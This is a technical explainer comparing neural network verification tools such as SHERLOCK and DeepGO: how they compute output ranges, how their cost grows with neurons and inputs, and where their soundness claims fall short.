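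When the relaxation isn't tight enough, the solver can branch by picking a variable t with a fractional value and creating two subproblems, one with t = 0 and one with t = 1. It can also add cuts, which are extra inequalities that exclude the fractional solution without excluding any solution where every t is 0 or 1. It discards a subproblem if its relaxation has no solution or can't improve on the best output found so far. The subproblems form a tree, and Dutta and colleagues measure the work by the number of nodes in this tree.

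Each hidden neuron has one binary variable, so a network with k hidden layers of N neurons has kN binary variables. In the worst case, the relaxations are too loose to discard any subproblems early, and the number of subproblems doubles with each extra neuron. An extra input adds one continuous variable and no binary ones. Inputs can still affect the time indirectly, because more neurons may be unstable when more inputs can vary.

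### What the local search can save

A good solution found early lets the solver discard more subproblems. For example, if a subproblem's relaxation allows outputs up to 7, the solver can skip it after finding an output of 8, but must explore it if the best output so far is 5. The local search finds good solutions with little computation because it follows the network's slope, which the MILP's constraints do not show directly.

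In 2018, Dutta, Jha and colleagues, in *Output Range Analysis for Deep Feedforward Neural Networks*, gave a condition for when this pays off. If a single MILP would explore N₁ nodes, and SHERLOCK explores N₂ nodes and makes K climbs, SHERLOCK is faster when

N₁ × T_LP > N₂ × T_LP + K × T_loc,

where T_LP is the average time to solve a relaxation and T_loc the average time for a climb. They could not predict N₂, because a new solution also changes the solver's later choices, so they compared the two approaches by experiment.

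But local search can't replace the final proof. Even if the first climb reaches the true maximum, SHERLOCK still has to prove that a MILP has no solution, which requires the solver to discard every subproblem. The number of subproblems depends on how loose the relaxations are, and a better starting point doesn't tighten them. A larger δ does help, because it lets the solver discard subproblems whose relaxations exceed the true maximum by a slightly larger margin.

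SobolBox, a Python tool described by Das (2026), searches without this last step. It samples the input region evenly and then improves the best points by local optimization, so it can find safety violations but not rule them out.

### Random networks

The 2017 paper's main experiment used 100 randomly generated networks with one output for each setting. Each input ranged from −1 to 1, the non-zero weights were random numbers in the same range, and the time limit was 20 minutes. The networks also differed in density, the share of weights that are not zero. The paper calls this the "sparsity fraction", though a higher value means a less sparse network. Times and rounds in the table are averages over the solved networks.

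| Inputs | Hidden layers × neurons | Density | Solved (of 100) | Seconds | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 × 10 | 0.5 | 100 | 0.47 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 2 × 10 | 0.5 | 100 | 0.72 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 5 × 10 | 0.5 | 100 | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| 5 | 8 × 10 | 0.05 | 100 | 0.01 | 2 |
| 5 | 8 × 10 | 0.2 | 100 | 0.16 | 2 |
| 5 | 8 × 10 | 0.5 | 64 | 40 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 8 × 10 | 0.8 | 44 | 167 | 3 |
| 5 | 8 × 10 | 0.95 | 40 | 51 | 2.5 |
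| 10 | 2 × 10 | 0.5 | 99 | 1.65 | 24 |
| 10 | 5 × 10 | 0.5 | 91 | 16.5 | 22 |
| 10 | 5 × 50 | 0.05 | 99 | 6.7 | 3 |
| 10 | 5 × 50 | 0.2 | 8 | 354.8 | 2 |
| 10 | 5 × 50 | 0.4 | 8 | 35.4 | 3 |
| 10 | 5 × 50 | 0.5 | 0 | – | – |

Adding neurons limits SHERLOCK much more than adding inputs. With two layers of 10 neurons at density 0.5, increasing the number of inputs from 2 to 10 made SHERLOCK about 3.5 times slower, but it still solved 99 networks. With 10 inputs at the same density, increasing the number of neurons from 50 to 250 reduced the number of solved networks from 91 to none.

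SHERLOCK also solved fewer networks when more of their weights were non-zero. It solved 99 of the 250-neuron networks at density 0.05 and only 8 at density 0.2. One likely reason is that each additional weight widens the possible range of a weighted sum. The ranges then grow faster from layer to layer, which requires a larger M and loosens the relaxations. Comparing 50 and 250 neurons therefore doesn't isolate the effect of neuron count, because at density 0.5 a neuron in the wider networks has about 25 non-zero incoming weights instead of 5.

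We can learn almost nothing about SHERLOCK from the result for 80 neurons at density 0.05, because nearly all of these networks must have had a constant output. An input can affect the output only through a chain of nine non-zero weights. There are 5 × 10⁸ possible chains, and the weights in each are all non-zero with probability 0.05⁹, so a network has about 0.001 such chains on average.

The average times are also unreliable when many networks are unsolved. They fall from 167 seconds at density 0.8 to 51 seconds at density 0.95, even though SHERLOCK solved fewer networks at 0.95. The time limit was apparently not strictly enforced, since the slowest solved network took 1,429 seconds, almost four minutes over the limit.

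Dutta and colleagues conclude that no approach they tested could handle dense networks with 250 or more neurons. SHERLOCK solved fewer than half of the 80-neuron random networks at the two highest densities, so their claim that it seems to scale "consistently" to dense random networks with up to 100 neurons is generous.

### A controller and a digit classifier

SHERLOCK did better on trained networks. It found the output range of a controller with 500 hidden neurons and of a 1,500-neuron network trained on a function of two inputs.

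The controller has 3 inputs, hidden layers of 300 and 200 neurons, and one output, which steers a simulated nonlinear system. Dutta and colleagues trained it to imitate model predictive control, a method that repeatedly plans a few steps ahead. For states with every coordinate between −0.5 and 0.5, SHERLOCK computed an output range from −2.68772 to 3.00263. An engineer can compare this range with the hardware's limits. For example, if a motor could only accept commands up to 3, this controller would exceed the limit for at least one of these states, because the true maximum is at most 0.001 below 3.00263.

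Dutta and colleagues tested SHERLOCK on the 350-neuron digit classifier. They took an image the network classified as a 5 and let a 5 × 10 block of pixels in the top left corner vary. The network picks the digit with the highest score, and SHERLOCK computed a range for each of the ten scores. The score for 5 stayed between 9.62 and 13.4. The highest upper bound for any other digit was 5.71, for the digit 3, so no change to these 50 pixels can alter the classification.

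Computing a separate range for each score was enough here because the gap between the ranges was wide. If two ranges overlap, the classification may still be safe, since one score may reach its maximum at an input where the other is also high. It would then be better to compute the range of the difference between the two scores.

Dutta and colleagues also looked for pixel changes that alter the network's classification. They needed only the local search for this, and it found changes that made the network classify a 0 as an 8 and a 1 as a 2.

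The paper gives no running times for the controller or the classifier. It also doesn't explain why 350 neurons and 50 free pixels were manageable but random networks with 250 neurons and 10 inputs were not. Perhaps changing pixels in the corner switches few neurons on or off.

### The 2018 version

In the 2017 version, each round solved a new MILP that only had to find an input whose output exceeded the threshold. The 2018 version maximized the output and stopped as soon as it found a solution above the threshold. If SHERLOCK raised the threshold, the solver could continue with the same search tree. Dutta and colleagues also calculated M by interval analysis and used a looser tolerance of 0.05.

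Dutta and colleagues tested SHERLOCK on 16 networks. Five have two inputs and come from known mathematical functions. The other eleven, ten with three inputs and one with four, represent a controller together with the system it controls. To predict the state after several steps, they approximated the system with a second network and connected copies of the two networks in a chain. Each additional step adds neurons and layers, but the inputs remain the coordinates of the initial state.

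The baseline was Gurobi solving the same encoding as a single MILP, without local search. The table shows results for seven of the three-input networks, with each approach running on one processor core.

| Layers | Neurons | SHERLOCK: time | SHERLOCK: nodes | Single MILP: time | Single MILP: nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 762 | 38 s | 685 | 56 s | 2,200 |
| 9 | 1,527 | 56 s | 483 | 2 min 11 s | 560 |
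| 14 | 2,292 | 8 min 11 s | 2,300 | 1 h 1 min | 16,000 |
| 19 | 3,057 | 1 h 7 min | 15,000 | 15 h 1 min | 150,000 |
| 24 | 3,822 | 5 h 57 min | 30,000 | timeout | – |
| 26 | 2,340 | 17 min 12 s | 24,000 | 18 min 58 s | 19,000 |
| 127 | 6,845 | 3 min 27 s | 1 | timeout | – |

The first five networks increase in size by exactly 5 layers and 765 neurons at a time, so they probably represent the same system over more and more steps. If so, they are close to a controlled test of how SHERLOCK's running time grows with the number of neurons. When the number of neurons increased 2.5-fold, from 1,527 to 3,822, the running time increased about 380-fold, because there were 62 times as many nodes and each took 6 times as long.

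Local search helped more as these networks grew. SHERLOCK was 1.5 times as fast as the single MILP on the smallest and 13 times as fast at 3,057 neurons. On the 26-layer network, however, its advantage was only about 10%. It also explored more nodes there than the single MILP, although the paper's text says it explored fewer on all six networks with more than 1,000 neurons and several layers. The single MILP was faster on eight of the ten networks with up to 1,000 neurons. The paper does not state the single MILP's tolerance either. If the single MILP had to find the exact maximum, part of SHERLOCK's advantage came from having an easier task.

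The 6,845-neuron network is the largest that SHERLOCK solved, but it required almost no search. The first climb reached the maximum, and the relaxation proved the bound without any branching, so the tree has a single node. The single MILP timed out on this network, which suggests that a good starting point can save a lot of time, but the result doesn't show that SHERLOCK can generally handle networks of this size.

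The encoding can fail on far smaller networks. In *Abstraction based Output Range Analysis for Neural Networks*, Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal (2020) adapted the encoding and ran Gurobi on an ACAS Xu network with 300 hidden neurons, without SHERLOCK's local search, but Gurobi did not return a result. They then merged neurons within a layer and replaced the weights with intervals wide enough to cover the original network. The smaller network was quicker to analyse, but its output range was too wide, and with the coarsest merging the upper bound varied by a factor of two depending on which neurons they had merged.

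### Control systems

After 2018, SHERLOCK's developers applied it mainly to neural networks used for control. *Sherlock* (Dutta, Kushner and colleagues, 2019) describes an artificial pancreas for people with type 1 diabetes. A network predicts a patient's blood glucose one hour ahead from the past three hours of glucose and insulin values, and SHERLOCK's methods determine which insulin doses keep the predicted glucose within a healthy range. Dutta and colleagues were also working to scale the tool from networks with a few thousand neurons to networks with hundreds of thousands.

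Chaining copies of a network takes a lot of computation over many steps, because each copy adds binary variables to the MILP. Computing the controller's output range for one step, calculating which states the system can reach, and repeating avoids the chain, but it loses the connection between the state and the controller's reaction to it. Suppose the state x is between −1 and 1, and the controller adds −0.5x at each step. The new state is 0.5x, so it lies between −0.5 and 0.5. If we only know that the controller adds something between −0.5 and 0.5, the new state could be anywhere between −1.5 and 1.5, so the computed range grows even though the true range shrinks. *Demo Abstract: Sherlock* (Dutta, Chen and colleagues, 2019) reports that combining intervals in this way failed on all of its benchmarks.

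*Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Systems Using Regressive Polynomial Rule Inference* (Dutta, Chen and Sankaranarayanan, 2019) replaces the network at each step with a polynomial plus an error interval. In the example, this could be −0.5x plus an error between −0.03 and 0.03, which puts the new state between −0.53 and 0.53. The method fits the polynomial to sampled inputs and outputs, then computes a guaranteed bound on its distance from the network. Flow\*, a separate tool for differential equations, calculates how the system moves until the next step. SHERLOCK analyses only one copy of the controller at a time, so a longer simulation no longer requires a larger network. The approach worked on 11 systems, the largest of which was a 17-dimensional quadrotor model.

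SHERLOCK produced results on four of five benchmarks in a friendly competition for such systems (Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues (2019), in *ARCH-COMP19 Category Report*). In one benchmark, a controller with layers of 300 and 200 neurons, the same size as in the 2017 paper, acted four times in a two-second simulation. The analysis took 41 seconds, 96% of it in SHERLOCK. Analysing a model car whose controller has a single layer of 500 neurons took 329 seconds, but SHERLOCK used only 2% of that time. The bottleneck there was Flow\*, which used almost all the rest.

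SHERLOCK still supported only ReLU networks in that competition, although the 2018 paper had described how to encode tanh with several linear pieces and an error margin, using one binary variable per piece. In *Verifying Nonlinear Neural Feedback Systems using Polyhedral Enclosures*, Akinwande, Sidrane and colleagues (2026) still find few scalable methods for neural feedback systems with nonlinear dynamics, and propose enclosing the dynamics between tight linear bounds.

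## Why does DeepGO's cost follow the number of inputs?

DeepGO only runs the network at chosen inputs, so it has no variable, equation or on/off choice for any neuron. With one free input, a few runs can be enough, but each additional free input multiplies the number of runs. The Lipschitz constant K determines how fast that number grows, and the guarantee depends on the value of K being correct.

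### The sawtooth bound

Let w(x) be the output we want to bound, for one free input x between a and b. It can be a score, a probability or the difference between two scores. Suppose the output never changes by more than K times the change in x. If we run the network at a point y, we then know that the output at any other x is at least

w(y) − K|x − y|.

The graph of this bound is an upside-down V with its tip at y. Each evaluated point gives another V, and taking the highest one at each x produces a sawtooth line that is still a lower bound. This line touches w at the evaluated points and dips between them. Ruan and colleagues took the idea from global optimization and trace it to a 1972 paper by Piyavskii.

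Between two neighbouring evaluated points p and q, the line falling from p meets the line rising to q at

x = (p + q)/2 − (w(q) − w(p))/(2K),

and its height there is

z = (w(p) + w(q))/2 − K(q − p)/2.

To find the minimum, DeepGO goes through these steps:

1. Run the network at a and b.
2. Calculate z for every pair of neighbouring points. The lowest z is a lower bound on the minimum, and the smallest output so far is an upper bound.
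3. Stop if the two bounds differ by at most the tolerance ε.
4. Otherwise, run the network at the x that belongs to the lowest z, and go back to step 2.

For the maximum, it applies the same steps to −w.

For example, if the two neurons of the absolute-value network have biases −0.3 and 0.3, the network computes w(x) = |x − 0.3|, whose minimum is 0. Suppose x lies between 0 and 1, K = 2 and ε = 0.05. The outputs at the two ends are 0.3 and 0.7, so the next point is 0.5 − 0.4/4 = 0.4.

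| Evaluated at | Output | Lower bound | Upper bound | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0.3 and 0.7 | −0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 0.25 | 0.05 | −0.2 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 0.55 | 0.25 | −0.075 | 0.05 | 0.125 |
| 0.1875 | 0.1125 | −0.075 | 0.05 | 0.125 |
| 0.3125 | 0.0125 | −0.03125 | 0.0125 | 0.04375 |

Each evaluation replaces the lowest dip with two shallower ones, both halfway between the old dip and the new output. For example, the dip at −0.5 and the output of 0.1 give two dips at −0.2. The evaluation at 0.25 removes only one of them, so the lower bound stays where it was. Ruan and colleagues state in their proof that the lower bound rises at every step. That isn't quite right when dips tie, but a tie only delays the search.

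The search stopped after seven evaluations. An evenly spaced grid would need 21, at a spacing of 2ε/K = 0.05, to guarantee the same tolerance for any function with this K. The search needed fewer because it could ignore most of the interval. Between 0.4 and 1, for example, the dips are now at 0.025, which is above the smallest output found, so the minimum can't be there.

### Several free inputs

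With two free inputs, DeepGO turns the problem into a search within a search. Define

φ(x₁) = the minimum of w(x₁, x₂) over all allowed x₂.

The smallest value of φ is the minimum we want, and φ has only one input, so the sawtooth method applies. The same K works because moving x₁ while keeping the best x₂ changes the output by at most K times the move, so φ can't rise or fall faster than that.

The difference is that we can't get φ(x₁) from a single run of the network. Each value takes a complete search over x₂. If every search needs m evaluations, the outer search calls m inner searches and the total is m². A third input adds another level inside these two, and n inputs take about mⁿ runs. With seven evaluations per search, as in the example, this comes to:

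| Free inputs | Network runs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7 |
| 2 | 49 |
| 5 | 16,807 |
| 8 | 5.8 million |
| 50 | about 2 × 10⁴² |

Seven evaluations per input is a realistic figure. Xu and colleagues adapted DeepGO to compute reference values for an ACAS Xu network with five inputs, and it needed around 13,000 runs. If those runs belong to a single search, that is between six and seven evaluations per input, since the evaluations multiply across the five inputs.

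The nested scheme is a standard technique. Grishagin and Israfilov's *Multidimensional Constrained Global Optimization in Domains with Computable Boundaries* also applies it to regions that aren't boxes, provided that a program can calculate their boundaries.

Errors also accumulate across nested searches. An inner search stops when it is within its tolerance, so the outer search works with slightly wrong values of φ. Ruan and colleagues prove that the total error is at most the sum of the tolerances at the different levels. With eight inputs and a tolerance of 0.05 at each level, the total error could reach 0.4. To keep it at 0.05, each level would need a tolerance of 0.00625. In the one-dimensional example, this tighter tolerance raises the number of evaluations from 7 to 11. Over eight levels, the same change would raise the total from 7⁸ to 11⁸, which is about 214 million, or 37 times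 as many.

Because of these errors, a reported lower bound may be slightly above the true minimum. The conference version of the paper defines the task so that each end of the reported range may be up to ε above or below the true one. SHERLOCK's range, by contrast, has to contain every possible output. To get the same assurance from DeepGO, a user has to widen DeepGO's range by ε at both ends.

Ruan and colleagues also describe an adaptive variant, based on a method from *Adaptive nested optimization scheme for multidimensional global search* (Gergel, Grishagin and Gergel, 2016). The plain scheme finishes each inner search before it returns to the outer one, even if the result can hardly matter. Suppose the output is |x₁ − 0.3| + |x₂ − 0.3|. At x₁ = 1 the output is always at least 0.7, but the plain scheme still makes seven evaluations there to find the minimum over x₂. The adaptive variant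 keeps all the searches open and makes the next evaluation in the most promising one. It can leave the search at x₁ = 1 unfinished once it has found much smaller outputs elsewhere. This lowers the average number of evaluations per input, but the search still has to cover an n-dimensional space.

### How network size still matters

The formulas above don't include the number of neurons or layers. Ruan and colleagues say their algorithm's performance is "not dependent on the size of the network", which is true in that an extra neuron adds no choice to the search. But the total time is the number of runs multiplied by the time per run, and a larger network can increase both.

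In a fully connected network, a run takes about one multiplication per weight, which is 182,300 for the digit classifier from the first section. If every layer has twice as many neurons, a run takes up to four times as long. This time grows much more slowly with network size than the number of cases in Reluplex or SHERLOCK, which a single extra ReLU neuron can double.

The effect on the number of runs comes through K and can be much larger. The method's guarantee requires a K that is known to be large enough, and Ruan and colleagues derive one for each type of layer. For a tanh layer it is ‖W‖, the norm of the weight matrix, which is the most the weights can magnify a change in their input. The same value works for ReLU, since neither function is ever steeper than 1. For sigmoid they give half of ‖W‖, although a quarter is enough. Multiplying the constants of all the layers gives a valid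 K for the whole network.

The product of the layer norms is usually higher than the true constant, because it is calculated as if every layer magnified the change as much as it can and no effects cancelled. In the absolute-value network, each of the two layers has norm √2, so the product is 2, which is the K in the worked example. The true constant is 1, because the two neurons are never on at the same time. With tanh in place of ReLU, the output is always 0, so the true constant is 0, but the product is still 2.

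The product of the layer norms can become very large in deeper networks. If every layer has norm 2, the product is 64 for 6 layers and 524,288 for 19. With a tolerance of 0.05, an evenly spaced grid over an input between 0 and 1 then needs about 640 points per input for the 6-layer network and more than 5 million for the 19-layer one. Choosing points adaptively would avoid many of these, but not everywhere, because a large K makes the dips deep and the search has to check them.

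The more inputs a network has, the more an overly large K lengthens the search. With K = 1.1 instead of 2, the search on |x − 0.3| needs three evaluations instead of seven. For eight inputs, the totals are 6,561 and 5.8 million, so a K that is less than twice as large makes the search almost 900 times as long.

### What happens when K is only an estimate

Ruan and colleagues' solution is to estimate K during the search. After each evaluation, DeepGO calculates the slope between every two neighbouring points, takes the steepest one and multiplies it by a factor η slightly above 1:

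K = η × the largest |w(q) − w(p)| / (q − p).

This K is usually much smaller than the product of norms, and it can be too small. Take |x − 0.3| again, with η = 1.1, and run the network only at 0 and 1. The outputs are 0.3 and 0.7, the slope is 0.4 and the estimate is K = 0.44. The "lower bound" is then

(0.3 + 0.7)/2 − 0.44/2 = 0.28,

which is only 0.02 below the smallest output so far. With a tolerance of 0.05, the search stops and reports a minimum between 0.28 and 0.3. The true minimum is 0, so the error is more than five times the tolerance.

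With a smaller tolerance of ε = 0.01, the search would have continued at x ≈ 0.045, found a slope of 1 and raised K to 1.1, which is large enough. Ruan and colleagues defend the estimate with a similar argument. They write that as the number of evaluations goes to infinity, the steepest observed slope approaches the steepest slope of the function, and η makes K a little larger than that, so the search still converges to the true minimum.

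The argument has two gaps. One is that the search never makes infinitely many evaluations. It stops when the bounds are close together, and it calculates them from the estimate of K, so an estimate that is too small also makes the search stop too early.

The other is that the observed slopes approach the steepest slope only if the evaluated points eventually fill the whole interval, which they need not do. The method is efficient because it skips parts of the interval. Suppose the function |x − 0.3| also has a narrow dip between 0.79 and 0.81, where the output falls to −1. A ReLU network can compute this function with a few extra neurons. With η = 1.1 and a very small tolerance, the search evaluates 0.045, 0.320, 0.351 and 0.289, and after that only points near 0.3. None of the slopes it measures is steeper than 1, so it never returns to the right-hand side and misses the dip at any tolerance.

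If K is too small, DeepGO can compute a range narrower than the true one, which can make an unsafe network look safe. DeepGO is therefore not sound when K is estimated. A K that is too small still can't produce a false counterexample, because the upper bound on the minimum is the output of an actual input.

According to the README that Ruan and colleagues published with their code, they set K before the search in the timing comparison with Reluplex and SHERLOCK, and estimated it during the search in the study of handwritten digits. The README doesn't mention any check that K was large enough in either case, and the paper doesn't report the values. The bounds in the timing comparison are valid if the chosen K was at least as large as the true one, but readers can't verify this from the paper.

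In the research that DeepGO builds on, K is often unknown. Strongin, Gergel' and Barkalov (2020), in *Adaptive global optimization based on a block-recursive dimensionality reduction scheme*, assume only that a Lipschitz constant exists, not that its value is known in advance. This is reasonable when the aim is to find a good solution to an engineering problem, because missing the optimum only means a slightly worse design, but in verification a missed minimum can be the case the user wanted to rule out.

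Using a K that is guaranteed to be large enough, such as the product of the layer norms, would fix this but requires access to the weights. It also reintroduces the dependence on depth and weight size that the estimate avoids. More evaluations at the start would make a false answer less likely but would not rule it out.

### The study of handwritten digits

DeepGO's largest experiment used seven convolutional networks with 5 to 19 layers and test accuracies of 95% to 99%. Ruan and colleagues chose 20 images, two of each digit, and four groups of 8 pixels, which they call features. For every combination of network, image and feature, they let the 8 pixels take any value from 0 to 1 and computed the range of the network's confidence in the original label, with ε = 0.05. This gave 560 ranges, each with eight free inputs.

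One of these ranges shows how the method supports a safety claim. The shallowest network correctly classified an image of a 0 with 99.95% confidence. According to DeepGO, changing the 8 pixels of the fourth feature could not lower this below 74.36%. Since the confidences for the ten digits add up to 100%, no other digit could get more than 25.64%, so the classification could not change.

Ruan and colleagues call this result "guaranteed", but it depends on an estimated K. It also depends on whether the ε of 0.05 was the tolerance for the total error or for the error at each of the eight levels, which they don't specify. If it was for the total, the confidence could be as low as about 69%, which is still enough. If it was for each level, the error could reach 0.4 and the confidence could be as low as 34%. Another digit could then have a higher confidence, and the argument would fail even with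 a valid K.

Another result holds regardless of K, because DeepGO produced an image that the deepest network misclassifies. Changing the pixels of the third feature in an image of a 9 lowered the network's confidence from nearly 100% to 1.8%, and the network classified the changed image as an 8.

None of the seven networks was safe for every image and feature. The sixth did best and the first three did worse. Ruan and colleagues conclude that networks with well-chosen layers are safer than very shallow or very deep ones, but seven networks and 20 images are weak evidence for this. The networks also differed in their types of layers, so depth may not explain the results. The shares of safe images are probably best read as upper limits, because a K that is too small can only raise them.

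The paper gives no running times for this study. With seven evaluations per input, one minimum would take about 5.8 million runs of the network. At a millisecond per run, that is about 1.6 hours, and all 560 minima would take more than five weeks. So the searches probably either used fewer evaluations per input or ran the network on many points at once. If they used only three evaluations per input, two were at the ends of the interval, and the estimate of K started from a single slope, as in the failed example above.

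Ruan and colleagues also write that DeepGO can work with "state-of-the-art networks with millions of neurons". They say AlexNet, an image classifier, has nearly 6.5 million neurons, about ten times the figure its developers gave. They did not test AlexNet or any network with millions of neurons. The networks in the timing comparison had at most 1,500 hidden neurons, and the digit classifiers took images of only 14 × 14 pixels. A convolutional layer with 64 channels has 12,544 neurons on an image of that size, so even 19 such layers would have fewer than 240,000 in total. The paper lists models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, as future work.

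The claim is still plausible if only a handful of pixels can vary and K is small. DeepGO only needs to run the network, and a few thousand runs would then be enough, which is feasible for AlexNet. But a photograph has many thousands of pixels, and if a property lets all of them vary, the number of pixels would be a bigger problem than the number of neurons. In their survey, Huang and colleagues, including Ruan, describe DeepGO as able to handle state-of-the-art networks but "restricted by the number of dimensions to be perturbed".

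### DeepGO's successors

The same group later built several related tools. DeepTRE (2019), which Huang and colleagues describe in their survey, computes lower and upper bounds on how many pixels of an image can change before its classification does, averaged over a set of test images. The bounds tighten as it runs, so a user can stop it at any time.

DeepQuant (Xu et al., 2020) uses much less computation but gives a weaker guarantee. It calculates how far an input can move before the network's answer may change, by dividing the margin between two confidences by the steepest slope in the neighbourhood. If the margin is 0.6 and the slope never exceeds 3, for example, every input within a distance of 0.2 is safe. To find the steepest slope, DeepQuant tests points around the current best one and moves whenever it finds a steeper slope. On the ACAS Xu network it took about 2,000 runs, compared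 with 13,000 for DeepGO, and came close to DeepGO's result. But this search is only sure to reach a stationary point, where small moves bring no improvement. There may be a steeper slope elsewhere, which would make the true safe distance smaller than the computed one. If the steepest slope in the example were really 6, the safe distance would be 0.1 instead of 0.2.

*Model-Agnostic Reachability Analysis on Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2023) extends the sawtooth method to recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step and carry information from one step to the next. The paper proves that these networks also have a Lipschitz constant by writing out the steps as the layers of an ordinary network. Its tool, DeepAgn, repeatedly computes output ranges to find the maximum safe radius, the largest change to an input that can't alter the classification.

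The experiments support the claim that the number of neurons has little effect on the running time. With inputs of fixed length, the average time was 118 seconds for a recurrent network with 16 hidden neurons, 241 seconds for one with 128 and 188 seconds for one with 256. But the time grew exponentially with the number of pixels that could change.

DeepAgn still estimates K from observed slopes and repeats the argument about infinitely many evaluations. In the paper's own tests, the tool reported a false safe radius when K was fixed at 0.1. It gave the correct radius when K was 1 or above, and larger values only made it slower. This is the same failure as in the |x − 0.3| example, but on a real network, and a user who didn't already know the correct radius wouldn't notice it.

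DeepAgn's results are therefore hard to judge. On one recurrent network, it found an average safe radius of 0.52, while POPQORN, a verifier that computes a cautious lower limit, found 0.02. An adversarial attack needed an average change of 0.84 to alter the classification. If POPQORN is sound, the true average must lie between 0.02 and 0.84. DeepAgn's figure is within that range, but the range is too wide to confirm it, because attacks often miss the smallest change that works. In a test on sound recordings, Zhang and colleagues give 0.1591 as the exact maximum safe radius but also describe the network as safe for changes of up to 0.2. These claims can't both be right if the two figures measure the change in the same way.

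*Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems* (Zhang, Ruan and Xu, 2023) presents another successor, DeepNNC, for control systems. DeepNNC treats the controller and the system it steers as a single function from the initial state to the state at a chosen time, and evaluates this function by simulating the whole system up to that time. Because it does not pass a range from one control step to the next, it avoids the growth in error that SHERLOCK's developers used polynomials to limit. The number of free inputs is the number of uncertain coordinates in the initial state, however long the simulation runs.

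DeepNNC also uses a separate K for each part of the interval. Where neighbouring points are close together, the estimate depends mostly on the slopes nearby, so the tool can use a small K in flat areas. This speeds up the search further, but makes the result depend even more on the points already evaluated. Zhang, Ruan and Xu present a proof that the tool is "sound anytime", meaning that its range contains every reachable state even if the user interrupts it. The proof assumes that each local K is large enough, which the estimate does not ensure. On |x − 0.3| with two evaluations, DeepNNC's formula with a factor of 1.1 gives the same K as DeepGO's, 0.44, and the same false minimum.

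The ranges DeepNNC computed on its benchmarks contained all the outcomes simulated from 1,000 initial states. Large errors on those benchmarks are therefore unlikely, though a narrow dip could easily fall between the 1,000 points.

*ReachLipBnB* (2022), a method for neural networks in autonomous systems, also uses Lipschitz bounds but combines them with branch and bound. Like a MILP solver, it splits the problem into parts and discards those that cannot contain the optimum.

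The number of free inputs has hardly changed since 2018. DeepGO's digit study had 8. DeepAgn allowed changes to 7 of the 8,000 values in a sound recording, and to at most 6 pixels in its tests on images of text. DeepNNC's most complex case was an aircraft with 12 state variables. Six of them started with uncertain values, each within a range one tenth as wide as in the original benchmark.

Zhang and colleagues say DeepNNC's efficiency depends mainly on the estimate of K and the number of inputs. To address the number of inputs, they suggest reducing the search to one dimension with a space-filling curve, a single line that winds through the whole input region. But the length of a line that passes within a given distance of every point grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so adding inputs would still greatly enlarge the range to search.

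## What do the side-by-side timings show, and how far can they be trusted?

Xu and colleagues list running times for Reluplex, SHERLOCK and DeepGO on ten small networks. Reluplex and SHERLOCK seem to slow down with more neurons, and DeepGO with more inputs. But the tools didn't solve the same problems, and DeepGO's large average speedup over SHERLOCK comes almost entirely from two networks.

Six of the networks use ReLU and have two inputs. The other four have two to five inputs and use tanh, which Reluplex and SHERLOCK can't handle. For DeepGO, each input could take any value from 0 to 10, and the tolerance was 0.01. Times are in seconds, and a timeout means the run took more than an hour.

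| Activation | Inputs | Layers × neurons | Reluplex | SHERLOCK | DeepGO | SHERLOCK ÷ DeepGO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 2 | 1 × 100 | 115 | 1.9 | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| ReLU | 2 | 1 × 200 | 838 | 2.4 | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| ReLU | 2 | 1 × 500 | timeout | 17.8 | 6.8 | 2.6 |
| ReLU | 2 | 1 × 500 | timeout | 7.6 | 5.3 | 1.4 |
| ReLU | 2 | 1 × 1,000 | timeout | 477.8 | 1.8 | 265 |
| ReLU | 2 | 6 × 250 | timeout | 588.4 | 15.1 | 39 |
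| tanh | 2 | 6 × 250 | – | – | 14.8 | – |
| tanh | 3 | 6 × 250 | – | – | 58.7 | – |
| tanh | 4 | 6 × 250 | – | – | 394.1 | – |
| tanh | 5 | 6 × 250 | – | – | 2,680.4 | – |

### Why DeepQuant is not in the table

Xu and colleagues ran the comparison to test their own tool, DeepQuant, which was faster than the other three. It averaged about 1.6 seconds on the six ReLU networks. On the tanh network with five inputs it took a little over two minutes, while DeepGO took nearly 20 times as long. But DeepQuant only searches for extreme outputs and can't prove that it has found them, so its times aren't directly comparable with those of the other tools.

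DeepQuant keeps moving to a better nearby point until there is none, then shortens its step. It is fast partly because it can evaluate many points at once on a graphics processor.

Suppose a network takes one input x between 0 and 1 and outputs the smaller of |x − 0.2| + 0.1 and |x − 0.8|. The search starts at x = 0.4, where the output is 0.3, with a step of 0.1. The output is 0.2 at x = 0.3 and 0.3 at x = 0.5, so the search moves to x = 0.3 and then to x = 0.2, where the output is 0.1. From there, every small step in either direction increases the output. The search shortens its steps until it stops and reports a minimum of 0.1, although the true minimum is 0, at x = 0.8.

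DeepQuant can also try points further away, which makes this kind of mistake less likely, but it is only guaranteed to reach a stationary point, like the bottom of the first valley. It can refute a safety claim but not prove one, because it has no lower bound on the outputs at points it hasn't tried.

Xu and colleagues recorded each tool's time once its error was within 0.01. A tool with both an upper and a lower bound can calculate its own error. DeepQuant has only one of these bounds, so someone must already know the right answer to tell when to record its time.

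### The effect of neurons

SHERLOCK's time rises from 1.9 seconds for 100 neurons to nearly 10 minutes for 1,500. Most of the increase happens between 500 and 1,000 neurons, where the time grows by a factor of 27 or 63, depending on which of the two 500-neuron networks is the baseline. Going from 1,000 neurons in one layer to 1,500 in six layers adds only 23%.

This uneven growth is probably related to what the networks had learned. Dutta and colleagues trained them on known functions with different numbers of local minima, so the rows differ in more than network size. A function with many local minima gives the solver more places to rule out. The 1,000-neuron network may be slow to verify partly because its function was difficult.

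Reluplex took about seven times as long on a network with 200 neurons as on one with 100, and it timed out on every larger network tested. These two measurements and four timeouts are consistent with exponential growth, but also with many other growth patterns.

DeepGO's times don't follow network size closely. It needed 1.8 seconds for the 1,000-neuron network and 6.8 seconds for one of the 500-neuron networks. But among the ReLU networks, the largest was also the slowest, and it took DeepGO 38 times as long as the smallest. Ruan and colleagues therefore go a bit too far when they conclude that more neurons and layers considerably affect Reluplex and SHERLOCK but not DeepGO. Without the 1,000-neuron network, we would probably say that DeepGO also slows down with size, though less than SHERLOCK does.

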